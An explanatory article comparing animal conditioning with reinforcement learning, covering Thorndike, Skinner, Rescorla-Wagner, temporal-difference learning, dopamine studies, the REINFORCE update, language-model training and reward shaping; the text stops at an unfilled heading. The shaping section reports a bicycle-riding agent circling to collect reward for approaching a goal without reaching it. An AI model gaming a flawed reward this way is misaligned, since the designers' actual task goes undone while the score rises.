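# Reinforcement learning and animal conditioning, and what changes when many agents learn together

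## What are operant conditioning and reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. Engineers have used it to build programs that play backgammon and Go, and AI companies now use it to train language models. The name comes from psychology. For more than a century, psychologists have studied operant conditioning, a form of learning in which the consequences of an action, such as food or pain, change how often an animal performs it. People often explain an AI system's learning by comparing it to an animal's, saying that the program got a reward much as a dog gets a biscuit. Whether the comparison holds depends on exactly how the animal and the program each learn.

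### Cats, rats and levers

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in 15 different cages that he called puzzle boxes, with food in view just outside. Each box opened differently, and the cat had to push the door aside, press a lever, pull a string, or do several of these in a row (Blaisdell, 2017, *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*). A cat new to the box squeezed at the bars and clawed and bit at whatever it could reach until it accidentally made the movement that let it out. Thorndike then put it back and timed it again. In the simplest box, the first cat to escape took 160 seconds, and by the 24th trial the same cat went straight to the latch and pressed it within 6 seconds (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). The times fell gradually, without the sudden drop that an insight would produce, and Thorndike concluded that the cat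 never understood how its movement opened the door.

He drew the law of effect from these curves and stated it in full in 1911. If satisfaction closely follows a response, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation, and the animal is more likely to repeat it when the situation returns. Discomfort weakens the connection, and greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change. On this account, the food strengthens a link between the box and the movement, but the cat does not learn that the movement produces food. Later experimenters found that rats do learn about outcomes, but the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms resemble Thorndike's version.

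B. F. Skinner, who published his first book on the subject in 1938, replaced the puzzle box with a chamber in which a rat could press a lever, or a pigeon peck at a disc, as often as it liked. He measured the rate of responding. He also dropped Thorndike's "satisfaction", which nobody can observe, and defined his terms by their effects. A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the action before it more frequent, and a punisher makes it less frequent. Either can be something that arrives, such as a food pellet, or something that stops, such as a loud noise. Extinction is the decline of an action after the reinforcer stops coming. Under these definitions, a food pellet that has no effect on a rat with a full stomach is not a reinforcer, and the experimenter has to find that out by trying. Skinner's animals also learned when to act. A pigeon that gets food for pecking at a red light and none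 for pecking at a green one soon pecks only at red.

Psychologists of the period also studied classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, whatever the animal does. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov sounded a metronome before feeding a dog, and after 20 to 40 pairings the metronome alone made the dog salivate. The two procedures differ in what happens if the animal does nothing. Pavlov's dog would have been fed even if it hadn't salivated, but a rat in Skinner's chamber gets no food unless it presses the lever.

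Sutton and Barto, the computer scientists who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, trace the use of the word "reinforcement" in animal learning to the 1927 English translation of Pavlov's book on conditioned reflexes. The field's name therefore goes back to Pavlov, who studied classical conditioning, although its basic idea, learning by trial and error, is Thorndike's.

### Agent, environment, policy and reward

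Researchers in reinforcement learning call the learner the agent, and everything it interacts with the environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and selects an action. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to select actions, usually a neural network that gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one complete run from a starting state to an end, and Rawat gives "trajectory" and "rollout" as synonyms.

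In a program that learns chess, the state is the position on the board, an action is a legal move, and an episode is a game. The reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, so almost every move gets a reward of 0. The field therefore also defines the value of a state as the total future reward the agent can expect from there on. A position one move from checkmate has a value close to 1, even though the agent has received no reward yet. Sutton and Barto write that the central role of estimating values is arguably the most important thing researchers have learned about reinforcement learning in six decades.

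The textbook points out that several of these terms have counterparts in the animal laboratory. A policy corresponds to a set of stimulus–response associations, and the red and green lights in the pigeon's chamber are two states. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors and an animal's muscles and sense organs. The computation of reward also falls outside the agent, even when it takes place in the same body or computer, because it defines the task.

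A reward indicates how well the learner did, but not what it should have done. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this with supervised learning, the more common method, in which every training example has a label giving the correct output, and the program adjusts itself to reduce the difference between its output and the label. Barto compares reward to the verdict of a film critic, who can pan a film without any idea of what a better one would look like. Because the reward doesn't identify the correct action, the learner has to search for better actions by trying ones it has rarely taken, even though each trial may earn less reward than a familiar action would have.

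### How the psychology met control theory

The idea of building Thorndike's law of effect into a machine dates back to the earliest computers. In 1948 Alan Turing described a "pleasure-pain system" that would choose at random when its instructions didn't specify what to do, then cancel those choices after a pain signal or make them permanent after a pleasure signal. In the early 1960s Donald Michie built a tic-tac-toe player out of matchboxes. Each box stood for one position and held coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. Michie chose each move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, he added or removed beads of the colours he had drawn, depending on the result. As in the law of effect, a move that led to a win became more likely to be chosen when the same position came up again.

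After that the idea nearly died out in computer science. Andrew Barto thinks this happened because researchers mistook supervised learning for trial-and-error learning, since both involve something called an error. A hypothesis about the brain revived the idea. Harry Klopf, a scientist with the US Air Force, proposed that single neurons seek a local analogue of pleasure and avoid a local analogue of pain. In the late 1970s the Air Force funded a project at the University of Massachusetts Amherst to evaluate the proposal. Barto joined as a postdoctoral researcher and Richard Sutton as a graduate student. Sutton had studied psychology and computer science at Stanford and had been writing to Klopf about the timing of stimuli in classical conditioning.

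The other half of the field came from engineering rather than the study of animals. In the 1950s, engineers working on optimal control studied how to steer a system, such as a chemical plant, to maximize or minimize some measure of its performance over time. The mathematician Richard Bellman showed that the value of a state equals the immediate reward of the best action plus the value of the state that follows, and that applying this equation repeatedly can solve the whole problem. His method, dynamic programming, involved no learning. It required full knowledge of the system's probabilities, and it usually computed backwards from the end, whereas a learner experiences events in forward order. It was also impractical for large problems. Backgammon has roughly 10²⁰ states, and Barto recalls an estimate that the fastest computers of the early 1990s would have needed over 1,000 years for a single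 pass through them.

Sutton's methods for learning from prediction errors, which grew out of models of classical conditioning, turned out to do Bellman's computation in the forward direction, from samples of experience. Chris Watkins completed the connection in 1989 with an algorithm called Q-learning, and Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) presented reinforcement learning to a conference of control engineers as a simple and direct approach to adaptive optimal control. The field still has ties to both animal learning and engineering. Sutton and Barto call it the form of machine learning closest to what humans and other animals do, but they also say they take an engineer's point of view and judge a method by how well it solves problems. By that standard, an algorithm is acceptable even if no animal uses it. The shared term "reinforcement" is therefore weak evidence that animals and algorithms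 learn by the same mechanism, and finding out whether they do requires comparing their learning rules.

### The REINFORCE update

The rule closest to the law of effect is also one of the simplest. Ronald Williams published it in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and it belongs to the policy gradient family: methods that make sampled actions more probable in proportion to the reward that followed. The agent plays out an episode with its current policy. Then, for each action it took, the training process adds up the reward that came afterwards and adjusts the policy's parameters:

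θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ ln π(A | S, θ)

θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. π(A | S, θ) is the probability that the policy gave to action A in state S, and ∇ ln π is the direction of change in θ that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. G is the total reward from that step to the end of the episode, and the step size α is a small positive number that scales each update. The update makes the policy more likely to repeat the action it just took, and the change is larger when more reward followed. If G is negative, the action becomes less likely. Thorndike's situation corresponds to S, his response to A, and his satisfaction to the number G, which determines how much the response is strengthened.

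For example, suppose an agent has one state and two actions, A and B. Its policy keeps a preference for each action and turns these into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each preference and divides each result by their sum. Both preferences start at 0, so both probabilities are 0.5. Suppose the agent samples A and receives a reward of 1, with a step size of 0.4. The update raises the preference for A by step size × reward × (1 − A's probability), which is 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2. It lowers the preference for B by step size × reward × B's probability, which is also 0.2. The preferences now differ by 0.4, so the probability of A rises to 1 / (1 + e^−0.4), or about 0.60.

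Practitioners usually subtract a baseline from the reward first, often the average of past rewards. With a baseline of 0.5, the reward of 1 counts as only 0.5, the preferences move by 0.1 each, and the probability of A rises to about 0.55, half as far. The baseline also lets the agent learn from failures. Suppose the agent samples B, which gives a reward of 0. Without a baseline, the update is zero and the agent learns nothing. With the baseline, the reward counts as −0.5, and the probability of B falls from 0.5 to about 0.45. Whether a reward works like a reinforcer or a punisher thus depends on the baseline. Averaged over both actions, the change in preferences is the same with or without the baseline, but the baseline can make individual updates vary less, which helps the policy learn faster.

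The effect of a reward also depends on the action's starting probability. With the same step size and no baseline, a reward of 1 raises an action's probability from 0.10 to about 0.19, but from 0.90 only to about 0.91. This is because the logarithm in the formula scales down updates for actions the policy already favours, which would otherwise gain probability faster simply because the agent samples them more often.

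Sutton and Barto show that, on average, the update points in the direction that increases expected reward, but any single update can be badly wrong. If the only reward comes at the end of a game, every move in a won game gets the same credit, including the blunders, and only the average over many games separates the good moves from the bad. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky named the problem of working out which actions caused a reward "credit assignment" in 1961.

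### Language models

AI companies train language models with variants of this update. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of writing, so it already has a policy when reinforcement learning begins. Given the text so far (the state), it assigns a probability to each possible next token (the action). The trainers then give it a task, such as a programming problem, and have it attempt the task many times. Each recorded attempt by one running copy of the model is a rollout. A grader scores each rollout. The grader may be a program that runs tests on the code or checks an answer, or a second model that judges quality. In one common scheme, the baseline is the group's average score. If two of eight rollouts pass and score 1 while six fail and score 0, the baseline is 0.25. The update then makes the tokens in the two successes more probable, with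 a weight of 0.75, and those in the six failures less probable, with a weight of 0.25. The trainers repeat this over many tasks, sampling new rollouts from the updated model. Working systems add refinements, such as a limit on how much one update can change the policy. A rollout can contain thousands of tokens but receive only one score, so an unnecessary step in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

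### One learner, fixed rules

Neither the rat in Skinner's chamber nor the agent with two actions changes the rules of its environment by learning. However skilled the rat becomes, the wiring between lever and food tray stays the same. In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, the environment is likewise a fixed set of probabilities, which give the chance of each next state and reward for every state and action. The agent's actions move it from state to state, but nothing it learns alters the probabilities. The single-learner picture is the assumption that one agent learns in an environment whose rules do not change in response to its learning.

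In Sutton and Barto's opening example, a program learns tic-tac-toe against an opponent that sometimes makes mistakes and always plays by the same rule. If the step size shrinks properly over time, the program learns the best possible play against that opponent, including moves that exploit its weaknesses. If the step size stays above zero, the program can also keep up with an opponent whose play slowly changes. In an exercise, they replace the opponent with the learning program itself, so that both sides learn, and ask the reader what would happen.

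Reinforcement learning has involved opponents that learn since its early days. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 learned by playing against itself, as did TD-Gammon, the backgammon program that made the field's reputation in 1992. Against a fixed opponent, there is a definite best policy, and a learner can get closer to it. Unlike an opponent that changes independently of the learner, one that learns changes in response to the learner's own changes, so playing a policy that beats it now may train it to win later.

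## Do animals and algorithms learn from the same prediction errors?

Under Thorndike's law of effect, food always strengthens the response that came just before it. Experiments in the 1960s showed that this account is incomplete, because an animal learns very little from a reward or punishment it already expects. Psychologists proposed a rule for learning from surprise, and computer scientists extended it into one of the main algorithms of reinforcement learning. In the 1990s neuroscientists matched recordings from monkeys' brains to the prediction error this algorithm computes. This is the closest match between animal conditioning and reinforcement learning, but neuroscientists now disagree about how exact it is.

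### Blocking

In the late 1960s the psychologist Leon Kamin trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then taught them to fear a three-minute noise that ended with an electric shock. A frightened rat stops pressing, so the drop in pressing during the noise measured what the rat had learned. After 16 trials, Kamin gave eight more with the same shock, but now a light came on together with the noise. Then he turned on the light alone. On his scale, 0.5 means that a signal has no effect on pressing and 0 means that the rat stops completely. These rats scored 0.45. Rats that had the same eight trials without the earlier noise training scored 0.05.

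Both groups had seen the light followed by a shock eight times. The rats in the first group already expected the shock when they heard the noise, and they learned almost nothing about the light. Psychologists call this effect blocking. Kamin also found that if he made the shock stronger when he first added the light, the rats did learn to fear the light.

In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a rule that produces blocking:

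ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of a cue, meaning how strongly the animal expects the outcome because of that cue, and ΔV is the change in V on one trial. The learning rate α is a number between 0 and 1. λ is the maximum strength that the outcome can support, and ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. The prediction error is the difference λ − ΣV. When the cues present already predict the outcome in full, this difference is zero and no cue gains strength.

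With a learning rate of 0.2 and a maximum strength of 1, the error on the first trial with the noise is 1 and the noise gains 0.20. On the second trial the error is 0.80 and the noise gains 0.16. After ten trials its strength is 0.89. If the experimenter then adds a light, the error on the first joint trial is only 0.11, so the light gains about 0.02. A light trained alone would have gained 0.20 on its first trial. After eight joint trials, the blocked light reaches 0.05. Without the earlier training, the noise and the light would each have reached 0.49, because they would have started at the same strength and split the available strength equally.

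The sum inside the brackets makes cues compete for credit, a problem that also arises when several language models share one reward. *Lecture 09 Rescorla Wagner rule* (Braun, 2020) lists other effects the rule covers, including extinction. If the experimenter omits the shock after the noise has reached a strength of 0.89, the error is −0.89 and the strength falls to 0.71.

Blocking does not prove that animals add up their predictions in this way. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) summarizes a rival family of theories, in which experience changes how much attention an animal pays to a cue and therefore how fast it learns about that cue. In these theories, a rat learns little about a redundant light because it stops attending to it. Attentional theories thus explain blocking by a change in the learning rate α, while Rescorla and Wagner explain it by a change in the error. The dispute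 over dopamine involves the same choice.

### The temporal-difference error

Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 rule treats a whole trial as one event. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) points out that the rule therefore cannot explain second-order conditioning or effects that depend on timing within a trial. In second-order conditioning, a dog first learns that a tone predicts food. The trainer then shows it a light followed by the tone, with no food, and the dog begins to salivate to the light. Under the rule, a trial without food can only produce a negative error, so the light should lose strength.

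Sutton's temporal-difference learning fixes this by computing an error at every step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward that arrives on this step, V(s) is the value of the state the learner is leaving, and V(s′) is the value of the state it enters. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds αδ to V(s). The error is positive when the reward just received and the prospects from the new state are together better than expected.

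Suppose a tone sounds, a short pause follows, and then food arrives with a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1, and start all values at 0. On the first trial, the only error comes when the food arrives. It is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so the value of the pause rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from tone to pause produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 before the food arrives, and the value of the tone rises to 0.25. The learner can't predict when the next tone will come, so the value of waiting between trials stays close to 0. On the third trial, the start of the tone therefore also produces an error, 0 + 0.25 − 0 = 0.25.

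| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error when the pause starts | Error when the food arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The error moves backwards from the food, through the pause, to the tone. By the tenth trial, the food produces no error. If the trainer withholds the food on that trial, the error is about −1 at the moment the food was due.

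Second-order conditioning follows from the same formula. If a light comes before the tone, the error at the start of the tone is 0 + 0.98 − 0 = 0.98, and the value of the light rises to 0.49 without any food. The effect doesn't last, because each trial without food also lowers the value of the tone.

This solves part of the credit assignment problem for a program that plays games. A good move in backgammon raises the estimated chance of winning as soon as the program makes it, so the program can learn from the move without waiting for the end of the game. In a design called actor–critic, one part of the program learns the values and the other adjusts the policy, using δ in place of the total reward in the REINFORCE update.

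### Dopamine neurons

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. A small group of neurons in the midbrain sends it to large parts of the brain. Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of single dopamine neurons in monkeys while the animals received drops of fruit juice. When juice came unexpectedly, the neurons fired a burst. Once a monkey had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. When the juice was due but did not come, their firing dropped below its normal rate. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, matched these three observations to the temporal-difference error. The observations correspond, in order, to the first row of the table, the last row, and the error of −1 when the food is missing.

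The recordings showed that dopamine activity goes together with surprise. *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz, 2001) tested this more sharply by repeating Kamin's blocking procedure with monkeys, using pictures as cues and juice as the reward. One new picture was added to a picture that already predicted juice, and another to a picture that predicted nothing. Juice followed both pairs, so the two new pictures came before juice equally often. Dopamine neurons later responded to the new picture that had come with surprising juice, but hardly at all to the one that had come with expected juice. The neurons therefore followed prediction errors rather than the pairing of picture and juice, but the experiment couldn't show that their activity causes learning.

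Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tried to create the error artificially. They used optogenetics, which gives chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein so that a laser can activate them through an implanted fibre. Their rats first learned that a sound meant sugar water at a port in the wall. For the next four days, a flashing lamp accompanied the sound. Since the sound already predicted the sugar, the rats should have learned little about the lamp. In one group, the laser activated the dopamine neurons for one second each time the sugar arrived. Some control rats received the same laser light but lacked the protein, while others had the protein but received the stimulation between trials.

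A day later, the researchers turned on the lamp alone. On the first test trial, the rats whose neurons had been activated during the sugar spent more time at the port than either control group. Across all three test trials, the difference was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055). In further experiments, the researchers replaced the sugar with water or withheld it, and activated the neurons when the sugar was due. The rats' visits to the port then declined more slowly, and some of the difference remained the next day without any stimulation.

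To check whether the laser simply made the sugar more rewarding, the researchers gave rats two flavours of sugar water and stimulated the neurons during only one of them. The rats later drank both equally. The stimulation thus seems to have taught the rats about the lamp without making the sugar more rewarding, as an artificial prediction error should.

In the temporal-difference account, the dopamine burst at a learned cue is also an error, the jump from the low value of waiting to the high value of the cue. The burst might instead carry the prediction itself, which the brain later compares with the reward. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, tested between these possibilities by silencing rats' dopamine neurons at the start of a cue that predicted reward. If the burst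 carried the prediction, silencing it would make the reward surprising again and abolish blocking. Blocking survived, but second-order conditioning failed, as it should if the error at the learned cue drives learning about the cue before it.

### Looking back from the reward

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, proposed a different explanation for these findings. In temporal-difference learning, the animal learns forwards: given this cue, how much reward will follow? In their model, the animal waits until a reward arrives and then looks back in memory for events that came before it more often than chance would produce. It converts the result into a forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

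p(reward | cue) = p(cue | reward) × p(reward) / p(cue)

For example, if a tone comes before 90% of rewards, and tones are three times as common as rewards, then reward follows 0.9 × 1/3 = 30% of tones. In this model, dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to learn its causes. The model also reproduces blocking and the standard dopamine recordings, so those results don't favor either account.

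Jeong and colleagues therefore ran 11 tests for which the accounts predict different results. They used a fluorescent sensor to measure dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice, a region where the evidence for prediction errors had been especially strong. In the simplest test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the response should be largest at the first drop and then shrink a little as the mouse comes to expect sugar in that place. Instead, the response grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they didn't have to learn that sugar was good.

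Other tests used a tone followed by sugar. When the researchers stopped giving sugar, the mice stopped licking at the tone, but the tone still produced dopamine long afterwards. A temporal-difference learner would have reduced the tone's value to zero. The researchers also looked for the backward movement in the middle column of the table but did not find it, and the response at the tone just grew. In another experiment, they taught mice a sequence of two cues followed by sugar while suppressing dopamine from the second cue until the reward. Their simulations indicated that a temporal-difference learner could not have learned the task under these conditions, but every mouse did.

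These results are strong evidence against the standard version of the error account, but weaker evidence against the account as a whole. To apply the temporal-difference formula to an animal, a researcher has to decide how the animal divides time into states, and different choices give different predictions. Jeong and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out every choice. The choice matters in one of their tests, where they kept giving sugar after every tone but added free sugar between trials, and the dopamine response to the tone fell. If the time between trials has no value, the formula predicts no change. But if waiting can acquire a value, free sugar raises it, and the error at the start of the tone, V(tone) − V(waiting), becomes smaller. The evidence on backward movement is also mixed. Earlier the same year, Amo and colleagues had reported a gradual shift of dopamine from reward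 to cue.

In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained rats with two cues that predicted different foods, then also gave one of the foods without a cue. The rats' approach weakened for the cue that predicted that food. A single value for waiting can't easily explain this, because raising it should weaken the response to both cues. Qian and colleagues compared free rewards with extra rewards that had their own cue. In both cases the original cue precedes a smaller share of rewards, so a simple backward-looking learner should lose the association equally fast. But free rewards weakened it more, as the forward-looking account predicts. In reply, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* argues that animals may treat two cues for the same reward as partly equivalent, which would protect the original association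 as long as some cue precedes every reward. That could be correct, but it means the retrospective model needs an extra assumption too.

### Dopamine as a learning rate

*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) kept the idea that animals learn from errors, but proposed that dopamine sets the learning rate α in the formulas above rather than the error δ. In this model, the brain computes the error elsewhere, by comparing how quickly the animal collects its reward with how quickly it expected to. Dopamine then determines how much the animal changes after that trial.

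In one experiment, thirsty mice heard a tone and then received a drop of sweetened water, whatever they did. They learned to lick in advance and to react faster when the water arrived. The mice with the largest dopamine responses to the first 100 rewards later showed the least preparation (a correlation of −0.85 across nine mice). If the size of the dopamine response were the size of the prediction error, larger responses should have produced more learning.

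The main experiment used short laser pulses that roughly doubled the natural dopamine response to the water. In five mice, the laser fired only on trials when the mouse had licked in advance. In six others, it fired only when the mouse had not. The first group ended up licking less than the second, the opposite of what should happen if dopamine strengthens whatever the animal has just done. The learning-rate model predicted this result. A mouse that already licks in advance collects the water about as fast as it can, so chance variation mostly makes a trial worse than expected, and raising the learning rate on those trials makes the mouse learn more from bad results. On trials without advance licking, chance variation mostly makes a trial better than expected, so raising the learning rate makes the mouse learn more from good results.

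When the researchers repeated the experiment with pulses that were longer and several times stronger than a natural response, the effect reversed, and the mice licked more. In another experiment, a light that predicted strong pulses began to trigger dopamine release on its own, but a light that predicted natural-sized pulses did not, even after about 750 trials.

This casts doubt on part of the earlier evidence, because natural bursts in this task last 0.2 seconds or less, while Steinberg and colleagues stimulated for a full second and didn't measure how much dopamine this released in awake rats. But a higher learning rate alone can't explain why their rats learned about the lamp. The error in a blocking experiment is close to zero, and multiplying it by a larger learning rate still gives a number close to zero. Coddington and colleagues accept this, and suggest that strong stimulation creates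 an error as well as raising the learning rate. The 2013 experiment therefore remains good evidence that dopamine can act as an error signal, but is weaker evidence that natural bursts do so. However, the 2023 experiment used small groups and a simple task in which the water came whatever the animals did.

### Newer results

Several recent studies keep the prediction error but complicate it. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset and colleagues, 2025) reports that dopamine neurons in mice discount future rewards at different rates, and that a neuron with a steep discount on one task tended to have a steep one on a second task. The brain seems to compute many errors at once, each with its own discount factor in place of the formula's single γ. *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (Qü, Tai and colleagues, 2025)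 reports signs that the expectation used to compute the error can involve inference, and isn't just a running average of past rewards.

Greenstreet and colleagues, in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (2025), found a prediction error that doesn't involve reward. Mice had to choose left or right depending on a sound. In the tail of the striatum, a part of the brain that helps select actions, dopamine reflected how unexpected the animal's movement was, given the sound. Manipulating this signal changed learning. The signal strengthened whatever the mouse repeatedly did after a given sound, whether or not the action was good, and it couldn't teach the task without reward errors. An animal could use such a signal to turn a rewarded choice into a habit. The standard temporal-difference formula has no term for this error.

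Even the reward signal depends on more than a stored value. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) trained rats to associate a cue with food, then let them eat until the food lost its appeal. The dopamine response to the cue dropped before the rats had experienced the cue together with the unwanted food. If the cue's value could change only through new prediction errors, it would have stayed high.

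Animals differ most from the standard algorithms in how the time between rewards affects learning. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, gave two groups of 19 mice the same pairing of a tone with sugar water, with one minute between trials for one group and ten minutes for the other. Mice with the one-minute gap needed 94 trials on average before they began to lick at the tone, while those with the ten-minute gap needed 8.8. Both groups took about an hour and a half of training, so the extra trials did not help the first group learn any sooner. The number of trials needed was inversely proportional to the gap for gaps from 30 seconds to ten minutes, but not at one hour, where the mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3.

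Mice given only six trials a day, one minute apart, learned no faster than those given 50 a day, which rules out a simple effect of novelty or a full stomach. Learning speed depends on the time between rewards, not between tones. When Burke and colleagues gave sugar after only half the tones, the mice needed 45 rewards to learn, about half as many as when sugar followed every tone.

In the worked examples above, the time between trials makes no difference, because each trial moves the value by the same fraction of the error. A version of temporal-difference learning that gives a value to the time between trials still needed more total training time when the gaps were longer. The retrospective model fits the behaviour better. It updates its associations only when a reward arrives, and it has to learn more from each reward when rewards are rare in order to weigh past events consistently. A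 temporal-difference model with its learning rate scaled by hand to the gap fitted almost as well, but the theory doesn't explain why the rate should scale.

Burke and colleagues also compared when two dopamine responses developed in the mice that got sugar after half the tones. The response to the tone appeared after about 25 trials without sugar, and the dip when sugar failed to come appeared only after about 107. In the table, the dip should appear before the response to the tone, or at least no later. Leaving out the food on trial 3 would give an error of −0.75, when the error at the tone is only 0.25. The observed order is hard to reconcile with the standard algorithm, although it might arise in a version where the animal learns that food is coming before it learns when. Much of the evidence for the retrospective model, including this study, comes from one research group in San Francisco,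 so tests by other laboratories will matter.

All of the models in these disputes have to produce blocking, and all of them compare what happened with some kind of expectation, so none of them revives the idea that pairing a cue with a reward is enough for learning. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, there is still strong evidence that dopamine acts as a prediction-like teaching signal, though it also carries other information and differs between brain pathways. The disputes have weakened the narrower claim that dopamine signals the same temporal-difference error that a program would compute.

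### Algorithms that predict nothing

The comparison also doesn't apply to every algorithm. The basic form of REINFORCE adjusts the policy without estimating values, as do many of the methods that companies use to train language models.

When trainers subtract the group's average score, something like surprise does play a part. If all eight attempts at a problem pass, each scores 1, the average is 1, and the difference is 0. The model learns nothing from a success it achieves every time, much as Kamin's rats learned nothing about the light. But trainers can compute the average only after the attempts are graded, and they don't keep it. Nothing predicts the score while the model is writing, so no error can move back from the final score to the step that made success likely. Some other methods train a second network to predict the final score from the text so far. With those methods, a token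 that makes success more likely can get more credit than the tokens around it, and the training is closer to the table above.

For such methods, "the model got an unexpected reward" fairly describes one number in the update, but it would be wrong to add that the model had expected less, unless the training includes a network that makes predictions. Coddington and colleagues fitted simple models to the behaviour of mice and found that a policy-learning algorithm of the REINFORCE type described it better than one that learned values. If that result holds for other tasks, algorithms with no value predictions may resemble some animal learning more closely than the algorithms that neuroscientists have been comparing with dopamine since 1997.

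## Does reward change behaviour in the same way in animals and algorithms?

Learners with different rules can still behave alike, so comparing the rules isn't enough to answer this question. Psychologists have documented several regular effects of reward on animal behaviour, and researchers can look for the same effects in algorithms. Only some of them appear, and which ones often depends on the algorithm.

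### Shaping

A hungry rat in a new chamber may go a long time without pressing the lever, and the experimenter can't reward a press until one happens. Skinner's solution was shaping, or rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour. The experimenter first gives food whenever the rat faces the lever. Once the rat does this often, the experimenter gives food only when it steps towards the lever, then only when it touches the lever, and finally only when it presses it.

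Engineers have the same difficulty when the only reward comes at the end of a long task. A common remedy, reward shaping, adds small rewards for progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The program rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that took it towards the goal and received no penalty on the way back.

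Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards leave an agent's best policy unchanged. A lecture on their paper, Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), gives an example in which an agent moves along a row of positions towards a goal. The agent loses 1 for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a step forward gains 2 and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back again then gains 1, so an agent with unlimited time does better by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for every step back fixes the problem, because going forward and back then loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

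The general rule gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, such as an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the extra rewards over a run that starts in state s₀. The first is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by one step, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms with Φ(s₁) cancel, and so does every later potential except the last. The last one also vanishes if the final state has a potential of 0, or if the run never ends and discounting shrinks the term towards zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, whatever route the agent takes. Shaping therefore changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, and the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra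 reward for moving between states can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

The rule guarantees what the agent should end up doing, but not how fast it will learn. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent with these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with each value estimate raised by Φ. Potential-based shaping therefore acts as an initial guess, and a poor guess can slow learning badly.

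Like other animal trainers, Skinner changed what the animal had to do to get food, whereas potential-based shaping leaves the task unchanged. A trainer also can't take food back when the rat steps away from the lever. Instead, the trainer soon stops rewarding the early steps, so the rat doesn't end up walking back and forth.

A closer equivalent in machine learning is a curriculum, a series of tasks that grow harder. In *The Animal-AI Environment*, Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023) tried one in a simulated version of Skinner's chamber. The agent saw a small image of a walled arena and had to find and press a button, then collect the reward that appeared beside it. In the curriculum, the agent first started right in front of the button, where it was likely to hit it by accident, and later started farther away. The researchers trained two algorithms for two million steps each, with and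 without the curriculum. PPO, a policy gradient method, never learned to press the button without the curriculum. With it, PPO solved the task from some starting positions, but overall it did not do significantly better than an agent acting at random. Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its environment, learned the task either way but did better with the curriculum, so gradual training can help a machine as it helps a rat.

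### Accidental reward

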